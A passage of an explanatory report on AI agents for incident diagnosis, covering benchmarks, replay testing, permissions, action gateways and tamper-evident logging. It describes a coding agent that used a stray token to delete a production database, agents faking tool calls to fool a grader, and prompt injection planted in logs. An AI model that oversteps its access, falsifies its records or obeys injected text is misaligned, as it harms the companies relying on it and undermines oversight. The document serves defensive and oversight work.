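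*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested models' reasoning without requiring them to search raw telemetry. Six open models, all now superseded, received ready-made alerts and could look up how the system's parts connect. Across 48,000 simulated scenarios, the best combination had the right component and type of fault among its three guesses in 36% of cases on one system and 9% on a larger one. GPT-5 then labelled 16 kinds of reasoning failure in a sample of 3,073 runs. Four kinds were most clearly associated with wrong answers: settling on one explanation too early, repeating the same reasoning without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted. When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. However, a hard incident could cause both the repetition and the wrong answer, so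 preventing the repetition might not correct the diagnosis.

Lu and colleagues recorded 5,000 investigations, in which ten combinations of agent and model each investigated the same 500 faults injected into a train-ticket booking system. The researchers mapped how each fault spread from service to service, so they could see whether an agent was looking in the right place. They classified by hand the 154 failures of one agent, ThinkDepth.ai, which had run once with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus and once with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some failures the agent never gathered the decisive evidence, in others it gathered the evidence but misread it, and in the rest it reasoned without using the evidence.

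The two models failed in different ways. In 64% of its 104 failures, Qwen had not checked the specific resource that would have revealed the fault, compared with 34% of Sonnet's 50. Sonnet misread what a signal meant in 43 of its 500 investigations and Qwen in 64, for example by blaming the caller when the fault lay with the service it called. These misreadings occurred in a larger share of Sonnet's failures (86%, compared with 62% of Qwen's) because Sonnet failed less than half as often. Sonnet more often reported a kind of fault that was not on the permitted list, doing so in 41 investigations, compared with 21 for Qwen.

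Even when an agent found the right cause, it often traced only part of how the fault spread. On the measure that Lu and colleagues used, if a fault spread across three links between services and the agent reported three links, two of them right, it would score (2 × 2)/(3 + 3), or 0.67. No combination averaged more than 0.67 on the incidents it diagnosed correctly. An engineer given such a diagnosis would know which service to fix, but could be wrong about which other alerts would then clear.

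Instructions can make an agent search more widely, but they don't seem to help it interpret what it finds. When Kim and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to form hypotheses about every type of metric, it looked at metrics it had previously ignored but misinterpreted data at about the same rate as before. Lu and colleagues had more success with an add-on that surveys the available data first and makes the agent check its reasoning before it answers. Accuracy rose by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points in all 14 configurations they tried, but agents misread signals about as often as before.

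Kim and colleagues attribute the main pitfalls to the shared agent design, because all five models fell into them at high rates. But the models were of a similar age and may have shared a weakness. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) later ran the same agent on OpenRCA with GPT-5.5, and it scored 31.8%, up from 12.5% in the earlier study. The scoring may differ between the studies, but such a rise is hard to explain if the design was the main obstacle.

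### When a consequence looks like the cause

In the recurring outage at Anthropic that Palcuie describes, Claude misidentifies the cause. While a language model writes an answer, its servers keep a key-value cache of intermediate results for the text they have already processed. If the servers lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts from the beginning, so requests on the graph roughly double when the errors appear, and later both fall together. Claude takes this for a shortage of capacity and recommends more servers, when the team needs to repair the cache.

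Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. A note in its instructions fixes this one case, but he expects it to keep confusing correlation with cause in all the others. He also worries that a new colleague would accept the capacity explanation immediately. Counting incoming customer prompts would probably show which explanation is right, since a surge in demand would raise the count but a lost cache would not.

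Huang and colleagues describe a similar error on OpenRCA. Asked about slow responses at around 02:15, a general-purpose agent blamed a counter of network errors because it had jumped the most. That counter is always noisy under load, so an engineer who knew the system would have ignored it. The real cause was an overloaded processor in one container. Its reading had moved much less, but from a baseline near zero.

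Engineers make this mistake too. At a large cloud provider that Huang and colleagues studied, an on-call engineer saw active database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Thirty minutes later he learned that fixing it hadn't helped. The fault was actually in a container whose processor use had climbed from 1.6% to 98%. He wrote down what he had learned, and six days later he used it to go straight to the faulty container in another incident. Someone has to record such lessons for the agent or build a system that does.

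### Simple set-ups against hand-built ones

Many published agents follow a hand-built procedure, with fixed stages, specialist sub-agents or votes. In October 2026 Bi and colleagues compared five of them with three much simpler set-ups on 90 incidents from eight public datasets. The first set-up sends the model a package of evidence and asks for a diagnosis in a single call. The second lets the model query the telemetry as a database. The third is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which writes its own analysis programs.

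With three mid-priced models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5), the simple set-ups ranked a true cause first in 65% to 77% of incidents on average. The hand-built agents did so in 16% to 53%, and statistical methods without a language model in 6% to 39%. The best single result was 88.9%, from Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol set to reason hard, which cost about 26 cents and took about 277 seconds per incident.

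One incident shows how a fixed procedure can mislead an agent. An inventory service had lost all the programs behind it, so the shopping cart's calls to it failed. The inventory service received no requests and therefore reported no errors, but the cart logged "Connection refused (inventory:9090)" 609 times during the fault. All three simple set-ups found this line and identified the inventory service as the cause. Flow-of-Action, a hand-built agent, chose a procedure with no step for reading logs and wrongly identified the cart. However, it was at a disadvantage because its original design expects an alert that states the type of fault. Bi and colleagues withheld that information because it would have given away part of the answer. They acknowledge that one case doesn't prove that fixed steps cause the lower accuracy.

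Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on two benchmarks. When both agents used GPT-5.5, Codex averaged 51.2% and OpenRCA's purpose-built agent averaged 16.8%. But when both used DeepSeek-V4, the purpose-built agent beat Codex on the OpenRCA benchmark, 28% to 20%.

EviRCA, built by Wang and colleagues, shows that fixed steps can work well. Ordinary code scans the telemetry for anomalies and summarises each one on a short card, and the model then reasons from the cards with a few read-only tools. With two different models, it got 40.6% to 43.9% of OpenRCA fully right, compared with at most 15.2% for earlier methods on the same models, and it used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens. Bi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs a hand-written description of each system. Their own single-call set-up also relies on code to select the evidence, so the two studies disagree less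 than their titles suggest. It seems safe to let code gather evidence as long as it covers every kind of telemetry rather than excluding some in advance. A team could reasonably start with a general agent and offer it playbooks as advice, which is also what Bi and colleagues suggest trying next.

### What the benchmarks leave out

An injected fault is simpler than most real ones because it usually has one cause, starts at a known moment and is often conspicuous. NSigma, a statistical rule that picks the metric that has risen furthest above normal, was right on 39% of Bi and colleagues' incidents and on eight of the ten that came with only metrics. Production incidents often combine a latent bug, a recent change and a safeguard that failed. The shop's review listed an unclosed connection and a load test that was too short, and a snapshot of Kubernetes components doesn't show load tests.

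The answer keys are also less reliable than they look. Bi and colleagues screened 542 incidents from the public datasets and kept only 348. In 69 cases, the period before the fault was supposed to be healthy but was not. In 56, they found no evidence of the fault in the telemetry, so an agent that failed on one of these may have failed because the data did not show the fault.

Snapshots don't change while the agent works. At 14:09 the shop's agent would have had three minutes of failures to examine, and some logs would not have arrived yet, whereas a snapshot can cover the whole incident. An agent tested on a snapshot can't restart a service to see what happens, and it isn't penalized for being slow or overloading the monitoring system. AIOpsLab, which injects faults into a running system, avoids some of these problems but still uses faults its designers thought of.

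Benchmarks also give the agent information that an on-call engineer has to work out, such as that something is wrong and roughly when it began. Bi and colleagues also supplied a list of candidate components, with 29 in the median incident. None of the answer keys they used includes "nothing is wrong". Palcuie complains that some benchmarks pack the problem into a clean prompt, which is not what an engineer faces at 3 a.m. The demonstration systems are open source, so the models' training data may include information about them.

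A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent will find the causes of a particular company's incidents. A low score is more informative, because an agent that often fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better with less help.

### A replay test on a company's own incidents

A replay test runs the agent on recorded data from the company's own past incidents. It takes more work than reading a leaderboard, mostly because the team must reconstruct what an engineer could have known during each incident.

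The team should take every incident from a fixed period, such as the last six months, because picking memorable ones would favour dramatic outages with unusually thorough reviews. Two engineers can then check each recorded cause against the telemetry and set aside the incidents where they disagree. Incidents that left no evidence belong in a separate group, where the right answer is that the cause can't be determined from the data. Incidents used to write playbooks also need their own group, because success there shows only that the agent can recognise a problem it has notes on. That is still worth knowing, since known problems can recur. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that 36% of incidents with a written troubleshooting guide happened at least twice.

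A test on 50 incidents can expose a poor agent but is too small to tell which of two good agents is better. If an agent is right on 70% of the incidents, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

The hardest part of replaying an incident is hiding what became known later. In a replay of the shop's incident, the agent's clock should start at 14:09, and every tool should return only what existed at the agent's current time. The metrics must not show the recovery at 14:27, which would point to the rollback. The code repository must not contain the later fix, and the ticket must have its original title rather than "Checkout outage caused by connection leak". The team also has to remove the review, the chat after the alert, and any playbook or archive entry based on the incident. Many companies delete detailed logs after a few weeks, so they need to start saving data before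 they plan the test.

A team can check for leaks by running the agent with the ticket and documents but no telemetry. If the agent still names the cause, the answer has leaked. Bi and colleagues guarded against leaks by removing the fault-injection tools' programs and log lines from their data.

The test set must include false alarms, such as a jump in traffic on the day of a sale. Suppose the shop gets 100 alerts, of which 20 are real incidents. The agent finds the right cause for 15 of these and gives a wrong cause for the other five. It reports that nothing is wrong for 60 of the 80 false alarms and invents a cause for the other 20. A test on real incidents alone would put its accuracy at 75%, but an engineer using the agent would see it name a cause 40 times and be right only 15 times, or 37.5%.

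The team should run the agent at least three times on each incident, because its answers can vary. Codex with GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes through the same 90 incidents. It got about a third of them right on some passes and wrong on others, compared with only 7% to 8% with GPT-6.1 Sol. The team should report how many incidents the agent solved every time, sometimes and never, because an on-call engineer gets one run and can rely on the agent only for incidents it solves every time.

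Before the first run, the team should write down exactly which answers it will accept. "A database problem" is too vague for the shop, because it would send the engineer to the wrong team. "The 14:00 release of the checkout service" is precise enough to act on. Google applies this standard to proposed fixes. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, its tests accept a rollback only if the agent names the right program and version, and a general suggestion to roll back counts as wrong. Extra suspects and honest admissions of failure deserve their own columns in the results, since a single score would hide them. (Whether the agent's stated confidence can be trusted needs separate checks.)

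Google also produces answer keys at scale, using three grades of label. Human experts verify the gold labels. Software generates the silver labels, which Google calibrates against the gold ones and requires to meet a minimum quality. Bronze labels come from automatic rules. To keep the gold set varied, Google regularly draws incidents from different groups for manual review.

Labels from automatic rules can make an agent look more or less accurate than it is. Suppose the rules label 90 of 100 incidents correctly, and the agent is right on 80 of those 90 but wrong on the rest. If its wrong answers in the ten mislabelled incidents differ from the labels, it matches 80 labels and its measured accuracy is correct. If the agent and the rules both wrongly blame the latest release in those ten, it matches 90 and looks better than it is. If the agent's 80 correct answers instead include the ten mislabelled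 incidents, it matches only 70 and looks worse than it is. A gold sample lets the team estimate the size of this error.

Collecting gold labels doesn't have to take much extra time. When an engineer at Google declares an incident mitigated, the software suggests which actions ended it, and she accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestions while she still remembers what happened. An engineer could record the cause of each incident in the same way. At five incidents a month, a company would have about 60 labelled incidents after a year.

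Google runs its evaluations every night on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release a new version of an agent. Recent incidents are less likely to be in a model's training data. The proposed fix is scored by exact match, while a language model grades the steps that led to it against those expert engineers took. After one failed diagnosis, the grader wrote a critique and filed a bug with a plan for improving the agent. A smaller company could run its own evaluations whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the playbooks, and have an engineer check some of the grades by hand. Riddell and colleagues chose a grader that was not one of the models being tested, because models may favour their own answers.

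An agent that does well on replays still has to handle incidents as they unfold. A team can test this without risk to production by running the agent in shadow mode, recording its proposals on live incidents but not carrying them out.

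## Limiting what the agent can read and change

Shadow mode is only safe if the agent can't carry out its own proposals. This limit has to come from permissions that other systems enforce, because a model can fail to follow an instruction not to act.

### Identity first, then access

The agent needs its own account, with its own credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to another system who is calling). Running it under an engineer's login is easier but gives it all her permissions, which are usually far more than one incident requires. Papapanagiotou and colleagues rule this out at Google, warning that a single bad prompt to an agent with a developer's standing credentials could bring down the systems that serve users worldwide. A separate identity also lets other systems block agents from actions reserved for people, and keeps the agent's actions apart from the engineer's in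 the audit record. If the agent misbehaves, the team can cut it off without locking out the engineer who is fixing the outage.

The new account should start with read-only access. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives an account only the access its task requires. Read-only access is enough for a useful investigation, as Kiro's triage agent and Google's AI Alert show. At the shop, the agent would need the metrics, logs and release history of the checkout service and neighbouring services, but not the staff's email.

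The agent gets write access later, for one task at a time, and the access expires. From 14:12 to 14:42, the shop's engineer might let the agent restore the previous version of the checkout service but change nothing else. With five such incidents a month, the agent would have write access for 2.5 hours, or about 0.35% of the time. A credential stolen the next day would be useless. However, expiry doesn't prevent a wrong action during the half hour, when the agent is most likely to take one.

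Every change should go through an action gateway, a separate program that checks each request and either carries it out or refuses it. The gateway holds the credentials for the load balancer and the release system, so the agent can't go around it. Google applies the same checks when an engineer works with an agent in a terminal, so the gateway also covers changes a person started.

### One request through Google's gateway

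The white paper uses several names for Google's gateway, including Actus and "Mitigation Safety Verification Agent". Calling the gateway an agent is confusing, because its purpose is to put deterministic checks between an agent and production.

Suppose a service runs in five cells, each handling 600 requests a second with capacity for 1,000. One cell is returning errors, and AI Operator plans to drain it by removing its entry from the load balancer, the program that spreads requests across the cells.

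AI Operator requests a drain by choosing it from the gateway's list of mitigations. It can't run a script to perform the drain. The gateway fills in the missing details to produce a precise plan that names the cell to remove.

The next step is a dry run, which shows what the plan would change without changing it. Google requires every system that agents act on to support one. Here it would predict that 600 requests a second will move to the other four cells. A dry run can miss consequences that nobody built it to predict. For the shop's rollback, it might correctly show the old version replacing the new one, but not that the old code can't read the new orders.

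The gateway then checks that the drain targets an open incident, which stops the agent from draining cells by mistake when nothing is wrong. It also checks for other actions in progress, such as an engineer draining a second cell for maintenance. Either drain alone would safely leave four cells handling 750 requests a second each, but both together would leave three cells handling 1,000 each, with no spare capacity. If the gateway judged each request separately, before the other had taken effect, it would approve both.

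The capacity check depends on the time of day:

| | Quiet afternoon | Busy evening | Regional peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per second in each of five cells | 600 | 720 | 850 |
| Requests per second in each of four cells after the drain | 750 | 900 | 1,063 |
| Share of each cell's capacity | 75% | 90% | 106% |
| Sensible outcome | carry out | ask an engineer | refuse |

Finally, the gateway calculates a risk score. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list some of the inputs (releases under way, the remaining failure allowance, other active incidents, the time of day) but don't give the formula. If AI Operator requests to act alone (L3) and the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, the gateway downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. The same agent might therefore be able to drain a cell alone in the afternoon but need approval in the evening. After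 carrying out a plan, the gateway keeps checking whether it worked.

The white paper doesn't directly address whether an engineer's approval should override a failed capacity check, but it requires that infrastructure tools be unable to take down production on their own, whoever calls them. This suggests the tool should refuse the drain at peak even if an engineer approves it, because the four overloaded cells would fail with or without that approval.

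### Why the checks are ordinary code

A team could instead ask a second model whether the drain looks safe. That would take less work than building a capacity check, and the model might notice a danger that no rule covers.

But checking whether 1,063 exceeds 1,000 requires only arithmetic. Ordinary code gives the same answer every time, and engineers can test it on thousands of cases before an incident. A second model may change its answer between runs, and the evidence that misled the first may mislead it too. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues found in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that agents deceived by false log entries often added true details, such as the exact version of the web server. These details make a false diagnosis harder for a person or a model to reject. The capacity check doesn't use the diagnosis as input, so persuasive wording can't affect it.

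None of the checks tests whether the diagnosis is right, so draining a healthy cell passes them all if there is an open incident and enough spare capacity. The checks also depend on accurate figures. If each cell could really handle only 700 requests a second, the drain on the quiet afternoon would cause an outage. A second model can still be useful as long as it can only refer requests to an engineer, not approve them.

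An agent can work under strict limits without leaving changes half finished. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a cloud engineering system that combines identity checks, narrow permissions and isolation. Each of the system's test runs ended in either a deployment it had verified or a recorded failure after a limited number of retries.

### How a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database

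On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. The agent was not investigating an incident, but the deletion shows what an agent can do with a credential that nobody meant to give it.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, one of the company's test environments, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. To fix this, it looked for a token that would let it delete a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production data and the backups attached to it were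 gone. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main facts. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, and Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume immediately. A person who deleted it in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

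Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS could have used one limited to a workspace or a single project, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Railway eventually recovered the data, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported on 30 April that both sides confirmed this.

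Some later reports describe the credential less carefully. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) calls it a "root API token", which describes what the token could do but not why it was created. Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to production. By Crane's account, nobody decided to do that, so a company that had never knowingly given an agent production access could have suffered the same loss.

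Crane had written safety rules into the project's instructions, and he concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Limiting the agent's account to staging would have prevented the deletion, provided the agent ran where it had no access to an engineer's files. A gateway like Google's would have found no open incident, and its dry run could have shown that the volume held production data.

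An undo period would have helped whether a person or an agent made the mistake. Eleven days before the agent's deletion, a Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that the API now also keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, and gave the agent's deletion as the reason.

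Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's own tool server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because any agent that can run commands and read an old token could still send requests straight to the API, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### The AWS outage and Amazon's reply

The facts of the second case are more disputed. The Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. According to The Decoder's summary, the newspaper's central claim is that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used.

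Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. A discussion page headed *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes that passage and a statement that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It describes the interruption as brief and limited to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper had reported a second outage involving AI tools, but Amazon says the claim that this one affected AWS is entirely false.

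Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The role would have let a person delete the system, though a person might not have chosen to. Amazon hasn't published its internal report, so outsiders can't tell why Kiro deleted the system or what the engineer saw beforehand. Blame matters less to anyone setting up an agent, because both accounts describe an agent with more access than it should have had. Amazon's remedies include mandatory peer review for access to production. The read-only credentials of Kiro's triage agent would not have allowed the deletion.

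### What can go wrong when the agent only reads

The deletion at PocketOS began when the agent read a file and found a token in it. Telemetry can expose secrets in the same way. If a programmer at the shop logs whole requests for debugging, the logs may contain customers' addresses and the session tokens that keep them signed in. An agent that reads those lines sends them to the company that runs the model, and it may copy them into a ticket that hundreds of employees can open.

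Railway lets administrators restrict an environment so that other members can still release code to it but can't see its logs, metrics or settings. An agent's account should have similar limits. The shop could strip tokens and card details from the logs before storing them, and limit the agent's access to the services involved in the incident.

Queries also use resources. At 14:09 the shop's order database has no free connections. An agent that queries it directly to count stuck orders needs a connection, and might take one that a customer's checkout was waiting for. The agent should instead read from a copy of the database or from metrics the monitoring system has already collected. Google sets rate limits specifically for agents, partly to keep them from using too many resources.

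Searching costs money even when nothing breaks. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) gives the price of querying logs in Amazon's CloudWatch as $0.005 per gigabyte scanned. If a company stores 2,000 gigabytes of logs a week, one search of the whole week costs $10. Ten sub-agents that each run 20 such searches would spend $2,000 on a single incident. If they searched only the relevant 15 minutes, each search would scan about 3 gigabytes, and all 200 would cost about $3. A cap on the data each query may scan therefore protects both the budget and the monitoring system.

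### When outsiders write in the logs

Anyone who can send the shop a request can put words in its logs. The log may record the username typed in a failed login, and a web server usually records whatever browser name the request contains. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a provider should record such text faithfully, but that doing so passes an attacker's words to every program that reads the log. A language model that reads the log may treat those words as instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

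Models vary widely in how often they obey instructions planted in the data they read. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted hostile text in cloud logs and similar records, then asked eight models to investigate and fix problems. The test intercepted every command, so nothing ran. Llama 3.3 70B tried to carry out the planted command in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 160. Shah's confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6 still allows a true rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰).

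Some models acted on old text that was not part of an attack. Shah included ten harmless records, among them reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs already made. Llama issued commands that met the test's definition of dangerous in 44% of these trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%. An agent that repeats an old repair because it appears in a log can cause an outage even without an attacker.

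Pasquini and colleagues planted false but plausible explanations of an error, each with a harmful fix, instead of open commands. They tested two kinds of agent on three demonstration systems, and the agents adopted the harmful fix in about 90% of 180 trials. When the researchers tried ordinary prompt injections on one of these set-ups, every attempt failed because the agents either recognised the text as an attack or ignored it. Both models in the study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are old, and current ones may do better. Still, an agent investigating an incident has to rely heavily on the error messages in logs, so this weakness may be harder to train away than following injected commands.

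A read-only agent can't carry out a harmful fix, but it can recommend one or leave an attack out of its brief. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested GPT-4o mini on artificial security logs that contained signs of attacks. Summaries were the most vulnerable task. With no defences, hostile text that imitated the log's formatting led the model to omit or play down the attack in 96% of summaries. With the strictest defence, which forced the model to choose from prepared answers, this still happened in 38%. Averaged over all tasks and types of hostile text, that defence reduced the attackers' success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. An engineer who reads only the brief would not know anything was missing, which is another reason for each claim to link to its source.

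Filters that scan incoming text for injections did badly in Shah's test. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 hostile texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. Telling the models to report problems but not fix anything worked better. Most models then followed the hostile instructions in few or no trials, but Llama still followed them in 30%. Shah recommends relying on permissions that allow reads and require a person's approval for changes, with ordinary code blocking the most dangerous kinds of command.

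Engineers' approval gives less protection here than it seems to, because Pasquini and colleagues designed their false fixes to convince engineers too. A gateway that allows only a short list of actions helps more. One false fix in their study was to install software from an outside source, which an agent can't request if that action isn't on the list. Another was to roll back to an old version with known security holes. The shop could prevent that by allowing rollbacks only to versions it had run in the past month.

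Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that masks text from outsiders before the agent sees it, so that a username becomes "User#12". It stopped every attack in their tests. To set it up, a program sends a unique marker through every public page it can find, looks for where the marker appears in the telemetry, and creates a template for each place. The three demonstration systems needed 84, 12 and 132 templates, and the researchers advise checking them by hand. A log line without a template goes through unmasked, so a team that changes its software every day would have to keep repeating the search. The templates also don't cover text that outsiders write elsewhere, such as the social media posts that Google's Detectr collects.

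Masking also removes evidence. Pasquini and colleagues report no loss of performance on AIOpsLab's incidents, but testers created those incidents by injecting faults, and what users typed seldom matters in such cases. On New Year's Eve at Anthropic, Claude linked about 4,000 accounts by the pattern in their email addresses. Masking replaces each value with the same label every time, so an agent could still have counted the requests from each account, but it could not have seen that the addresses looked alike. Engineers can still read the original logs, so the agent would have had to ask one of them to look.

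## Recording every action the agent takes

Engineers need a log of an agent's actions to find out what it did during an incident, because its permissions show only what it could have done. During the outage, they can use the log to check whether the agent has already acted on the part that is failing. Months later, when the detailed telemetry is gone and nobody remembers much, the log may be the only record they have.

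### Five entries from the checkout incident

Suppose the shop's engineer had let an agent investigate the checkout failures and carry out the rollback. Some facts stay the same throughout the session, and each entry repeats them: the agent's name and version, the model it ran on, the incident number and the session number. Each entry also points to a stored copy of the text the model had received when it made the request. The remaining facts differ from step to step:

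| | Time | Recorded by | Authority | Request | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:10:05 | metrics system | standing read access | share of checkout requests failing, 13:50 to 14:10 | 40% since 14:06 | nothing |
| 2 | 14:11:20 | release system | standing read access | all releases since 13:00 | checkout version 52, at 14:00 | nothing |
| 3 | 14:12:30 | log store | standing read access | connection timeouts in checkout logs, 14:00 to 14:12 | search cut off after 30 seconds, incomplete | nothing |
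| 4 | 14:20:40 | action gateway | engineer's permission, 14:12 to 14:42 | dry run: restore checkout version 51 | would replace version 52 on 12 machines | nothing |
| 5 | 14:22:00 | action gateway | engineer's permission, 14:12 to 14:42 | restore checkout version 51 | finished at 14:27 | version 52 to 51 on 12 machines |

Entry 3 shows that the search of the logs never finished, so the engineer would know not to trust a brief that ruled out connection timeouts. Entry 5 gives the versions before and after the change, which someone would need to undo it. The engineer spent the eight-minute gap before entry 4 checking that the old version could read orders written by the new one. Her work isn't in the agent's log, so a full timeline of the incident needs other records.

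The stored copy of the model's input helps in investigating a suspected attack. If an outsider had planted a false explanation in the shop's logs, the copy would show whether the agent had read it before recommending the rollback.

Companies that run such agents already record the agents' actions. According to Somarouthu, Kiro's triage agent logs every step and links each claim it posts to the query behind it. Google stores a trace of every AI Operator run in a database. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require a complete, unchangeable record for each agent identity, so that authorised people can reconstruct what the agent did.

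### OpenTelemetry's format for agents

A team could invent its own field names, but its monitoring software wouldn't recognise them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry, publishes conventions for recording what agents do. Each operation, such as one tool call, becomes a span, which is a record with a start time, an end time and named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and the project's list of standard fields cover most of what the shop needs:

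| What an investigator wants to know | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|
| Which agent, and which version of it | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Which model the agent asked for, and which one replied | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Which session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| What text the model received | `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| Which tool call, with what settings | `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
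| What the tool returned | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| Which incident, on whose authority, and what changed | none, so the shop adds its own |

The record has two fields for the model because the model that responds isn't always the one the agent requested by name. A provider can point a general model name to a newer version, so an agent that worked well in May could behave differently in June even though nobody at the company changed anything.

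By default, the standard software does not record the text a model receives, because that text is likely to contain personal data. A team that keeps the default settings will know when its agent called a model, but not what text the model received.

The conventions are still in Development, OpenTelemetry's label for work that may change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Software written for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep using the old names until someone switches it over, so two tools at the same company may record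 the same fact under different names. The shop can still adopt the format if it writes the version number into every entry, so that someone searching a year of logs knows which names to look for.

### Why the tools write the log

The program that runs the agent's loop can record tool calls as it sends them. This is easy to set up and good enough for debugging, but the record is only as reliable as that program. A log written by the model would be less reliable, since models sometimes report steps that never happened, such as the restart that Roy and colleagues found in one diagnosis.

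In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models falsified parts of such a record. They were taking a cybersecurity test that ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. At least 96 of them, or about 7%, contained faked tool calls. In one, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command had run instead. The agents were trying to fool an automatic grader that they believed would read their transcripts. (OpenAI had not set up a grader of that kind.)

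OpenAI ran these models with reduced safeguards on tasks that were sometimes impossible, so the 7% figure doesn't indicate how often an operations agent would fake a tool call. But the tests show that a transcript can be wrong about which command ran, usually the fact an investigator most needs.

The system that receives a request can record what actually arrived, so at the shop, the metrics system, release system and log store would record the agent's reads, and the gateway would record its changes. The gateway should write one entry before it makes a change and another afterwards. If it crashes in between, the engineer can see from the unmatched first entry that a rollback may be half finished. If it can't write the first entry, it should refuse the change. If the same rule applied to reads, the agent would be useless whenever an outage affected the log's storage, so the shop might let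 reads continue and note that entries are missing.

The log should also be append-only, so the tools can add entries but nobody can alter or delete them until a set date. This guards against people as well as agents, because an engineer may want to change or remove an embarrassing entry, and a clean-up script may delete the wrong month's entries. To correct a mistake, someone adds a new entry that refers to the old one. The log should be kept in a separate account, where the tools have permission to add entries and the agent has no access.

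### How a hash chain exposes edits

Storage settings can fail, and an administrator may be able to change them. A hash chain makes later edits visible even then. A hash function turns any text into a short value, and the same text always produces the same value. In the chain, each entry stores a value calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's value:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the record of step i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the value stored with the record.

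A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous value by 31, adds the new record and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the records 12, 30 and 45 produce the values 12, 02 and 07. If someone later changes the 30 to 31, recalculating the chain gives 12, 03 and 38, which don't match the stored values. Removing the second record or swapping it with the third also produces a mismatch. With the toy function, it is easy to find a change that goes undetected, such as changing the 30 to 130, which leaves the values the same. For a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different record that produces the same value.

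The chain doesn't stop someone with full control of the storage from changing entry 2 and recalculating every value after it. Deleting entry 5 would be even easier, because the first four entries still form a valid chain. The shop can detect both by sending the newest value and the number of entries to another account every minute. An intruder would then have at most a minute to alter a new entry undetected.

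A valid chain doesn't show that an entry was true when a tool wrote it, or that the tools recorded every action.

### Finding actions that nobody recorded

If the shop's agent used a stray token, as the agent at PocketOS did, its request would bypass the gateway and go straight to the hosting company. The hash chain would be intact, but the log would have no entry for the request.

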